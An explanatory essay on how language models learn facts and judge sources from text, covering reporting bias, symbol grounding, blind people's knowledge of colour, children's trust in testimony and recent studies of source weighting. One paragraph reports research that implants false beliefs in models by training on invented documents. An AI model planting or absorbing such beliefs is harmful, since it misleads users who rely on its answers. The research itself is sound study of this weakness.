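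AI researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people mention them. Newspapers don't report that people breathed, and few recipes tell the cook to take eggs out of their shells. A model that matches how often people mention things can therefore be badly wrong about how often those things happen. It can still infer many obvious facts from related text. Stories about drowning, for example, imply that people need air.

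Failed experiments are harder to infer. If 100 laboratories test a useless drug, five might get a positive result by chance. If journals then publish all five positive results but only ten of the 95 negative ones, a third of the published studies will support the drug, compared with a twentieth of all the studies conducted. The five positive results are independent in the sense that no laboratory copied another, but they mislead readers because most of the negative results were never published.

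Retelling can also remove information about how strong the evidence is. A study of 12 patients may report that a diet "might reduce" headaches. A press release may then say that the diet does reduce them, and a thousand web pages may repeat that claim. A trial with 10,000 patients that finds no effect may get only a few mentions. A careful reader can look up both studies and compare their sizes. Pretraining weights each claim by how often and in what contexts it appears, and neither directly indicates how many patients took part.

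Some knowledge, called tacit knowledge, never reaches the page because people can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who wrote the 2026 paper with the computer scientist Simon Thorne, studied a case in which the missing knowledge was simple. Scientists in several laboratories tried to build a new type of gas laser from circuit diagrams. The diagrams showed a heavy capacitor wired to the top electrode. Because of its weight, builders stood it on the bench, and the laser did not work. People who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied that group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the connecting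 wire short. The short wire was essential, though at first many builders didn't know why. People later understood the reason and wrote it down, so tacit knowledge can become text over time.

Experts also make judgements that leave almost no written trace. Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that challenged the standard design of their detectors. One called it "professionally done", but the physicists decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised the style of people who reject relativity. Physicists learn much of what they need for such judgements from conversation, and those who ignore a paper seldom publish the fact. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might make similar judgements from written clues, such as where a paper appeared, but they doubt that these clues can replace an expert's sense of what is relevant.

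### Whether models improve only because people write more

Collins and Thorne draw the stronger conclusion from this that when models suddenly get better at a type of question, it is often because people have discussed that type of question in writing or developers have trained the answer into them. They don't deny that better designs and training methods also help, but they say that models fail on kinds of questions that people haven't yet written about.

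Collins and Thorne's main example is the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version in which the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne think the change came from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or a correction by the developers.

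In April 2025 they tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they tested recommended switching boxes to win the car. The ten people whose answers they counted all considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. The first box contains a goat two times out of three, so keeping it is the better choice for anyone who wants a goat.

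This striking contrast comes from a test that was not entirely fair. Fourteen people replied, but Collins and Thorne left out four, two because they gave no explanation. The question also omits which prize the contestant wants. Another result in the paper counts against the argument. Collins invented a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly, although probably no one had discussed that version online. Collins and Thorne call this success a puzzle.

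They also predicted that models would solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, because people would read about it in their paper. If models do solve it, their explanation and better reasoning would account for the result equally well. A test with unpublished puzzles would be more informative.

Newer systems have answered questions that human writing did not settle. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had no published proofs. GPT-5 also worked out how unfamiliar machines operated by choosing its own tests, although psychologists had written about similar machines. Training on problems with checkable answers can improve a model without any new human discussion, because the reward comes from checking the answer. The claim that models fail on questions nobody has discussed is therefore false for mathematics. Collins and Thorne did expect machines to contribute in fields with fixed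 and agreed rules, so the theorems don't refute their view of less settled sciences. They are also right about facts that nobody has written down. A model that reasoned better still wouldn't know about a laser builder's unrecorded habit, though it might be able to work out from physics why a short wire matters.

### Which claims text carries well

Text is most reliable for claims that many people have reason to check independently, that they can easily get wrong in different ways, and whose errors they notice and report. Examples include the date of a public event, the boiling point of a common liquid and the command that installs a popular program. Australia's capital is a borderline case because many people check it, but most who get it wrong choose the same city.

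Mathematical proofs and computer programs are special because the text can include both a result and a way to check it. A reader who doubts the author can work through the proof or run the program.

Text is a poor guide to slow or rare harms, since most people who follow bad advice never learn that it was bad and so don't report it. It is also a poor guide to manual skills, treatments whose failed trials nobody published, and events in places where one organisation controls what everyone may write. In the last two cases, the published accounts may agree, and a reader who has only those can't tell whether they agree because they are true or because conflicting accounts are missing.

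## Whether a learner without the relevant senses can learn from words

A long-standing objection to learning from text alone is that words mean nothing to a learner who can't connect at least some of them to experience. If so, a base model learns no facts about the world from its training text, however well the text records what people have found out.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

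The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described this as the symbol grounding problem in 1990. His best-known example, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells, is a system that has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. The argument has four steps:

1. The learner looks up a word and finds only other Chinese words, none of which it understands.
2. Looking those up leads to more Chinese words, and eventually back to the first.
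3. Definitions alone therefore can't tell the learner what any of the words mean.
4. At least some words must get their meaning in another way. For Harnad, this is the ability to pick out what they refer to by using the senses and acting on things.

Not every word has to be learned through the senses. Someone who already knows "horse", "young" and "female" can learn "foal", "mare" and "filly" from definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, examines how large a learner's starting vocabulary has to be.

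Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, beyond meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). A printing press can print a correct railway timetable, for example, but the timetable has meaning only for the people who read it. He was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped to solve the problem by combining them with neural networks. A language model is a neural network, but it is pretrained only on tokens, so the objection still seems to apply.

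One reply is that ordinary text contains much more than definitions, including patterns that match the world. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and other stimuli were. Their judgments of colours reproduced the colour wheel, on which red passes through orange to yellow and eventually back to red.

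The wheel alone doesn't show which colour is which, though. Suppose a learner knows only how similar each of 12 evenly spaced hues is to the others. Rotating the wheel or flipping it over leaves every similarity unchanged, so there are 12 × 2 = 24 equally good ways to match the words to the hues. If the learner then sees one hue and hears its name, two ways remain. A second named hue leaves only one, unless it is directly opposite the first.

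Text also includes statements that blood is red and grass is green. Anyone who knew what blood and grass were could use these to work out which colors "red" and "green" name without seeing a sample. But a learner with no senses has the same difficulty with "blood" and "grass". Defenders of learning from words alone can answer that a large enough set of connected facts may fit the world in only one way. Harnad could accept this and still object that a learner confined to words never matches them to the world.

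### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

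The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with the kind of praise B usually gave. A takes the reply as a friend's opinion, but the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to and no earlier message contains a suitable answer.

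The story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A corpus contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system can't learn the relation from it. They accept, however, that programs published with tests of their output give a learner partial grounding.

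They also gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, a plea for help with a bear, and its replies were useless. Current chatbots give sensible advice. That counts heavily against the prediction that systems trained on text would fail such tests, but the octopus had a much harder task because it had read only one pair's messages, while a chatbot has learned from survival guides, news reports of bear attacks and descriptions of what people can do with sticks. The chatbots' success doesn't refute the definition, which makes understanding depend on a link to things outside language, because good advice doesn't prove that a model has such a link.

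### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks critics of this kind all argue that language models can't genuinely think because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he mainly attacks the premise that thought requires senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental images. It seems conceivable that such a being could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that what is conceivable is possible unless something rules it out, and he finds nothing in current cognitive science that rules this out. The concept of two probably doesn't depend on sensory experience, though the concept of red plausibly does.

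He then supposes that a being that could think also receives text. It might read that Obama was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017 and came from Hawaii. It could then think about Obama, as newspaper readers who have never met him do. The name reached both the being and the readers through a chain of speakers that began with Obama. This is a direct answer to Harnad and to Bender and Koller, because on this account the community that uses the words links them to the world, and not every learner has to make that link again.

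Chalmers accepts that such a being would lack a full grasp of "red" and wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. Its knowledge of the physical world would be largely structural, like knowing the layout of the colour wheel without having seen a colour. But he cites evidence that language models acquire nearly the same layout of colours and directions as models that also learn from images. He also cites evidence that brief further training can adapt a text model's representations for controlling a body. The example of the 12 hues would lead us to expect this, because once a learner has the structure, a few samples are enough to connect it to the world.

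The argument shows at most that a thinker without senses is possible. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think, and the reply about Obama works only for a being that already thinks. The argument removes one reason for denying that a model can learn facts from text, but doesn't address the others.

### What blind people know about animals

People born blind provide the nearest human test. John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone told that marigolds are yellow might repeat it while believing that yellow was a texture. Later research contradicts the marigold example. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that colour belongs to physical things and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* describes a 1978 study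 by Gloria Marmor in which blind adults ranked pairs of colour words by similarity. The colour wheels drawn from their answers closely resembled those of sighted people, apart from a few swaps, such as gold with yellow.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested more detailed knowledge. They gave 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults cards with animal names in Braille or print. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

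The average orderings of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, but individual blind participants agreed less with the usual order. On size, blind participants averaged 50% agreement with a separate sighted group, compared with 81% for sighted participants. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears as larger than cows, or giraffes as taller than elephants.

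The sorting task gave a more surprising result. Kim and colleagues asked the sighted participants to describe their piles and scored how brief and consistent the descriptions were.

| Feature | How easily sighted people described it (higher is easier) | Correlation between the blind and sighted groups' sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

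Blind people agreed least with the sighted about animals' colour, even though people can often describe a colour in one word. If blind people learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings. An animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep can all be white.

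The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was also sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants (55%) correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants said skin.

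### Inference or word statistics

Another possible explanation is reporting bias, where people seldom mention an animal's colour even though it is easy to describe. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed collections of text and argued that sighted people's language does little to help someone learn the typical colours of animals.

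Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, objected that blind people might not need explicit inference even for shape and texture. They used word vectors produced by simple algorithms, like those that recover maps from text, and measured, for example, whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The results partly matched the judgements of both blind and sighted people, and matched much better for shape than for colour. The vectors also contained information about which animals are related, so if blind people do infer an animal's appearance from its relatives, they could have learned those relationships from the same word statistics.

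In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019), Kim and colleagues agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance and said the dispute was about how people use it. On every feature, blind and sighted people had more in common with each other than with the algorithm. The algorithm also made mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. This is good evidence that people do more than track which words occur together. It is weaker evidence about current language models, which are far more powerful than the algorithm Lewis and colleagues used. As Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues point out in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (2024), a system with no built-in rules of inference can still pick up inferential knowledge from text.

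### Why storybooks are colourful

Blind people might learn about animals partly by touching pets or toys, but they can't learn about colours by touch. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, therefore asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped one object serve its purpose but was irrelevant or distracting for the other, as with a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers.

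Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and the effect was statistically the same size in each. A separate group rated how useful it was for each object to be colourful, and these ratings predicted blind participants' answers (a correlation of 0.82) about as well as sighted participants' answers (0.84). The explanations differed, in that a sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

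Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that had learned only from text. Like the blind and sighted participants, it gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, though its answers correlated less with people's (0.50) than the two human groups' did with each other. For the differences within pairs, GPT-4's answers correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not significantly with those of sighted people (0.23). GPT-4 may have learned more as blind people do, but with only 30 pairs, the gap between these correlations could be chance. Although it had never seen a manual, GPT-4 explained its answer about the manual by referring to most of those "I've seen", which is a reason a sighted writer would give.

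GPT-4 may also have reached similar answers in a different way. People can't remember everything they hear, and in earlier studies only about half of blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white. GPT-4 names even an axolotl's usual colour, pink. With so much text to draw on, it has less need to infer an object's appearance from its function. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it makes such inferences.

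Blind people, sighted people and models also largely agree about what others can see or hear. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) described scenes in which someone glanced or stared at an object from beside it, across the street or a block away. Blind and sighted adults gave very similar judgements of whether the person would perceive it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 largely agreed with both groups, but underestimated how much people can perceive.

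### Lacking one sense and lacking all of them

These studies show that people can learn a great deal about what a sense reveals without having that sense. But a language model lacks far more than sight. Blind people touch and hear things and move among them, and they already know what a book, a child and a distraction are when they reason about a storybook's colours. Locke thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description but not its colour, because blind and sighted people can both connect "round" to things they have held, while a blind person can connect "white" only to other words. Kim and colleagues could not fully rule out experience from other senses as an explanation of their results.

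An experiment with gestures suggests that the other senses matter. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to convey words without speaking. Blind participants were as likely as sighted ones to gesture for things people handle, such as spoons, but less likely to gesture for animals or large objects such as bridges. When they listed features in words, the two groups shared much of their knowledge but differed in the details, especially for animals.

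Nobody has studied a person who never had any senses. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention in this debate, could touch, smell and taste, and was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born without any working senses would never develop the ability to think. Even if he is right, that would not settle the question for machines, since a human brain may need stimulation to grow normally and a neural network doesn't.

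Researchers can add a sense to a model more easily than they can take one from a person. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 30 models and found that those trained on both images and text did no better than text-only ones on questions about sensory knowledge. The models did worse on visual questions than on those about other senses. Either text already supplies most of what such questions require, or developers haven't found a good way to combine the two kinds of training. Yang and colleagues think the second more likely. Adding visual input wouldn't satisfy Sutton either, because he asks for actions and rewards.

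Blind people also can't check claims about colour by looking. Most know that school buses are yellow, but only because sighted people have said so. They can, however, get feedback from other people on what they do. Marmor's participants said they had learned about colours from chance remarks about rubies and sunsets, and from conversations about how to dress to please sighted people. A blind person who misunderstood which colours go together could discover the mistake from a friend's comment on their shirt, whereas a model in pretraining can only read comments about what other people did.

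## How people and language models judge whom to believe

Blind people learn about colours from sighted people, but when two people disagree about the colour of a shirt, a blind person still has to decide whom to believe. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that human communication depends on such decisions. People gain much from listening to others, but listening also exposes them to mistakes and lies. If everyone believed everything they heard, liars would benefit until listening was no longer worthwhile. Sperber and colleagues therefore claim that humans have mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, for filtering what they hear.

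A hearer can judge the source of a claim, its content, or both. Suppose a stranger outside a station says that the last train has gone. To judge the stranger's competence, the hearer may consider whether he knows the timetable. To judge his honesty, the hearer may consider whether he drives a taxi and so might gain from lying. The hearer may also remember catching a later train last week, which is a reason to doubt the claim whoever makes it.

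Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that hearers' vigilance is also the main reason speakers are honest. Taxi drivers have little to gain from lying about trains if they know that travellers will check the departures board. Even a careless hearer gets some protection, because other people's vigilance discourages many lies.

### Children who choose between speakers

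Young children can't observe germs or the shape of the Earth (Pasquini et al., 2007), so they have to rely on what other people tell them. Psychologists have therefore tested whether children believe everyone equally. In a well-known experiment, reported in *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced children aged three and four to two adults, only one of whom named familiar objects correctly. The children could then learn names for unfamiliar objects from either adult. Those who could consistently say which adult had been reliable or unreliable preferred the names that the accurate one gave.

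Children also favour informants who are more confident, more benevolent or better placed to know, according to *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*. Some of their preferences have nothing to do with knowledge, such as the bias reported in *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants*. But the same paper cites evidence that children give more weight to a speaker's past accuracy than to the speaker's age or accent.

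A speaker's confidence can influence young children as much as her accuracy. Popular Science's *Pretty Big Liars* describes an experiment in which 96 children aged four and five watched videos of two women. One said hesitantly that whales live in the water, and the other said confidently that they live in the ground. When the women then talked about unfamiliar animals, the four-year-olds were as likely to believe the confident woman as the accurate one.

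Children find dishonesty harder to deal with than incompetence. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred a kind speaker to a malevolent one, but children did not understand until four that a statement was false when it came from someone they knew to be a liar. Their ability to recognise a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive kept improving through their fifth and sixth years.

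Three-year-olds can even keep trusting someone who repeatedly misleads them. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal and colleagues (2010) had an experimenter hide a sticker and then indicate the wrong place. She told some children the sticker was there, and for others she put an arrow on the empty location. All the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to search in the opposite place, but those who heard her speak kept believing her. The children could evidently learn from being misled, so their difficulty was specific to speech.

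### How much children check for themselves

In the naming experiments, children judge a speaker against what they already know. They learned from other people that English speakers call a ball "ball", because they couldn't find that out by looking at one. They are therefore comparing one person's words with many others'. A child who has never seen a whale also relies on other people's words to judge a claim about whales. A learner that had only text could make the same comparison by noticing that a page about whales living in the ground conflicts with everything else it has read about them.

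Other experiments do let participants check claims against the world. Clément et al. found that most four-year-olds trusted an informant who had been accurate, but not when the informant contradicted what they had seen. Three-year-olds were less selective about whom they trusted.

*The Quest for Truth* reports that between 29% and 43% of children who tested a surprising claim and found it false still endorsed it, depending on who the experimenter was. They may have endorsed it out of politeness, since people of all ages sometimes agree aloud with claims they privately doubt.

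Checking claims personally accounts for only part of children's vigilance about what they are told, and probably for a smaller part of adults'. Patients can't test a surgeon before an operation, so they go by the surgeon's reputation and by whether the advice fits what they already believe. All these ways of judging require prior beliefs, but people don't need to have acquired those beliefs first-hand.

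### Whether belief comes before doubt

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in the early 1990s that people cannot understand a statement without briefly believing it, and that rejecting it takes a second, effortful step. In one experiment, people read statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words and learned after each one whether it was true or false. On some trials, another task interrupted them. The interruptions made people more likely to remember false statements as true, but not to remember true ones as false. If people could understand a statement without believing it, the interruptions should have caused both errors.

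Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 article, thinks we can learn little about ordinary gullibility from such results. Participants had no opinion about what an unfamiliar word meant, so they had nothing to check the claim against. When people know something about the subject, they notice contradictions quickly. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites experiments in which readers slowed down at claims that conflicted with what they knew, even when their task required them to ignore the conflict. Mercier concludes that people are hard to fool, and that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to persuade those who aren't already inclined to agree.

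The two views can both be right if people accept by default what they have no reason to doubt, but quickly notice what contradicts their beliefs. This makes people harder to persuade, but doesn't necessarily make them better at finding the truth. Someone who is sure that Sydney is Australia's capital will distrust a correct atlas. The vigilance Mercier describes also gives little protection against errors that contradict nothing the hearer believes, such as the idea that boiling makes bitter cassava safe.

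### Why prediction rewards recognising sources

A base model has no stake in whether it is deceived, but telling atlases from holiday forums lowers its loss, and the saving is easy to calculate. Suppose that 90% of the journal articles that discuss a certain herb claim that it interferes with a certain drug, and that only 30% of forum posts do. Suppose also that the corpus contains equal numbers of each. A model that can't distinguish articles from posts does best by giving the claim a probability of 0.60 everywhere, and its average loss is

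−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

A model that can distinguish articles from posts can assign the claim a probability of 0.90 in articles and 0.30 in posts. Its average loss is about 0.33 on the articles and 0.61 on the posts, or 0.47 overall. Recognising the source therefore lowers the loss by 0.20 per passage. It would not lower the loss on this question if 60% of articles and 60% of posts made the claim.

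The model usually has to infer the source from the text. Suppose a passage opens with a phrase that is 20 times as common in articles as in posts. The odds that the passage is from an article rise from 1:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. The best prediction for the claim is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.87. Pretraining rewards a model for getting good at such inferences across thousands of kinds of source.

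The loss does not depend on who is right, as with Australia's capital. The model has learned who says what, much as an atheist historian can predict what a medieval bishop would say about miracles. But the historian also has a view about whether miracles happen, and a base model may have nothing comparable.

Vigilance still depends largely on knowing who says what. A developer who wants a chatbot to answer as journals do can build on the distinction the model has already learned between journals and other sources. But someone has to choose the journals, because the training loss doesn't favor them over other text.

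### Telling the model where a text comes from

Developers can also give the model each document's source directly. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then removed the addresses so that the model would also work without them. The loss covered only the document, so the model could use the address but was not trained to predict it.

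A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained in this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. On a test of common sense, the model trained with addresses scored 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia website and 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. It had evidently learned to associate the trivia site with better answers.

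The training may have worked without teaching the model which sites to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average score was again 56.7%. A random string shows that certain documents belong together but reveals nothing about a site's reputation. Gao and colleagues propose two explanations and don't choose between them. The model might still work out from the documents themselves which groups are most useful, or it might just organise the text better, without any knowledge of quality.

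Later experiments tried labels closer to a judgement of quality. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model given web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the results of ordinary training on 100 billion, but that quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) showed that the scores had been too coarse. A score with only three levels did not help, while one at least ten times finer worked about as well as the addresses. Giving the model both brought no lasting further benefit. The scores rated how educational a page was, and the corpus had already excluded the worst pages, so these results show little about how a model would use labels for truth.

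Labels can also make a model worse at recognising sources when no label is given. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with and without labels describing the hidden rules behind each text. The models trained with labels were worse at inferring those rules from short prompts, though with long prompts they inferred them as well as the other models and did better on the tasks. A model that always receives the label gets less practice at working out the source from a few words.

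### Absorbing more from a reliable source

Recognising a reliable source would come closer to trusting it if a model learned more from what that source said. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with an existing model and a made-up code. They gave famous people nonsense names, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and trained the model in two stages:

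1. The model saw definitions of the nonsense names, along with questions and answers about the people. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as labels for two sources. Definitions with the first label always fitted the answers. If one of them defined "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the second label never fitted.
2. The model saw definitions of new names with the same two labels, but no questions or answers about them.

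When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new names, its answers agreed more with the definitions that carried the reliable label. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well. It had learned in the first stage to absorb more from one source than from the other.

The model could also rely too much on a source. In another version, when the labels were right about the source's reliability 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the generally reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source, even though the answers in its training text contradicted the false ones.

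The effect was small, and the text was artificial. It is also unclear why, on a more direct test, the model absorbed definitions with a new label better than those with the reliable one. It may have learned to discount the bad source more than to favour the good one. In the main version of the experiment, a simple classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity which label a definition had carried. The source seems to have affected how much the model learned without leaving a readable record of where the fact came from. People also remember sources imperfectly. *The effect of disagreement on children’s source memory performance* found that children were more accurate at remembering that they had been told something than that they had seen it, while earlier studies had found the opposite tendency.

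In this experiment, "reliable" meant consistent with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a widespread conspiracy theory or misunderstanding could therefore make a bad source look good. If most of the text gives Sydney as Australia's capital, a website that repeats this error will seem reliable, and the model may absorb more of its other claims.

Even an explicit warning may not stop a model from absorbing a falsehood. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on invented documents that contained false claims. Some documents began with a notice that they were synthetic and that someone had inserted them to make the model believe something false. The notice weakened the effect, but the models still partly came to treat the claims as true. This resembles Gilbert's finding that people may retain a statement but lose the information that it was false.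 Models trained with an instruction to pretend that the claims were true did not come to treat them as true, which suggests that a model can keep a claim separate from its ordinary answers if the training text presents it as make-believe.

### Weighing one source against another

Researchers can test which sources a trained chatbot believes by showing it new ones in a conversation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting statements about fictional people, places and products, such as two dates of birth. They measured how much the models' answers changed when each statement came with an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with more readers and social media accounts with more followers.

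These preferences resemble the trust people place in institutions. But Schuster and colleagues could reverse them by repeating the information from the less credible source, even though repetition adds no evidence the way agreement among independent witnesses does. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences, so developers can correct much of this weakness.

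The models did much worse with real newspapers. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Learn2Discern benchmark, in which a model answers a question with a number and then reads that a named news source gave a particular figure. That figure is either correct or too high or too low by a factor of two or three. The benchmark measures how far the model moves from its first answer. It uses 132 news sources of known popularity that experts have rated for reliability.

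In nearly 670,000 trials, 13 models barely distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones. A model that always changed its answer more for the more reliable of two sources would score 100%, and chance would give 50%. All the models scored 51% or 52%. Popularity affected them about twice as much as reliability, although both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that improved on their first answer, but no better at using the source's reliability.

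Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked the models to rate each source before reconsidering their answers. The ratings agreed moderately well with the experts' (a correlation of 0.41). But how much the models changed their answers correlated only 0.46 with their own ratings, and 0.09 with the experts'. The models could therefore distinguish reliable newspapers from unreliable ones to some extent, but made limited use of this when revising their answers.

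The test assigned figures to newspapers at random, so the best newspapers were as likely as the worst to give an absurd answer. A careful person told that a respected newspaper had given a figure triple a country's literacy rate might doubt that the newspaper had said so, and keep their original estimate. Ashkinaze and colleagues partly addressed this by telling two models that a web search had confirmed the attribution, but this made little difference. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025, so the scores don't describe the best models of late 2026.

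### Knowing who is reliable and acting on it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) included newer models and gave them the sources' records, so the models did not have to remember anyone's reputation. The researchers presented two observers who disagreed, one of whom had been right more often. They asked the models which observer had the better record and, separately, which report they supported. They then swapped the two records and left everything else the same. They also varied whether the reports were independent or came from one original observation.

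| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after exchanging the records (percentage points) | Effect of independence on choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

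All six models could identify the better record, but they did not all use it. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the observer who had the better record, while exchanging the records did not change Qwen3.8-27B's choices. GPT-5.4's choices depended little on records but heavily on whether reports were independent. Zhang and colleagues did not mark any of these choices as wrong, because the cases had no known answer. Still, ignoring the records is hard to justify when nothing else distinguishes the two observers.

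Instructions can change these habits. Zhang and colleagues gave two Qwen models, each with 27 billion weights, a structured list of the facts. Adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence raised the effect of the records by 39 and 47 percentage points, so the models could already use the information. When a trusted record settled what had happened, nearly all the larger models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, however differently they had weighed the sources before.

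### Impossible statistics

Models can also fail to use what they know about the content of a claim. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described a sound method but sometimes reported impossible statistics. In the clearest case, a survey of 2,400 people had a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a result near 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should be about 3.5 points wide, nearly 60 times the reported width.

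When Pradhan and Goley showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the problem at least 95% of the time. The best model caught a subtler error in a marketing example only 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim, so the request for a review may have prompted criticism whether or not a claim was flawed.

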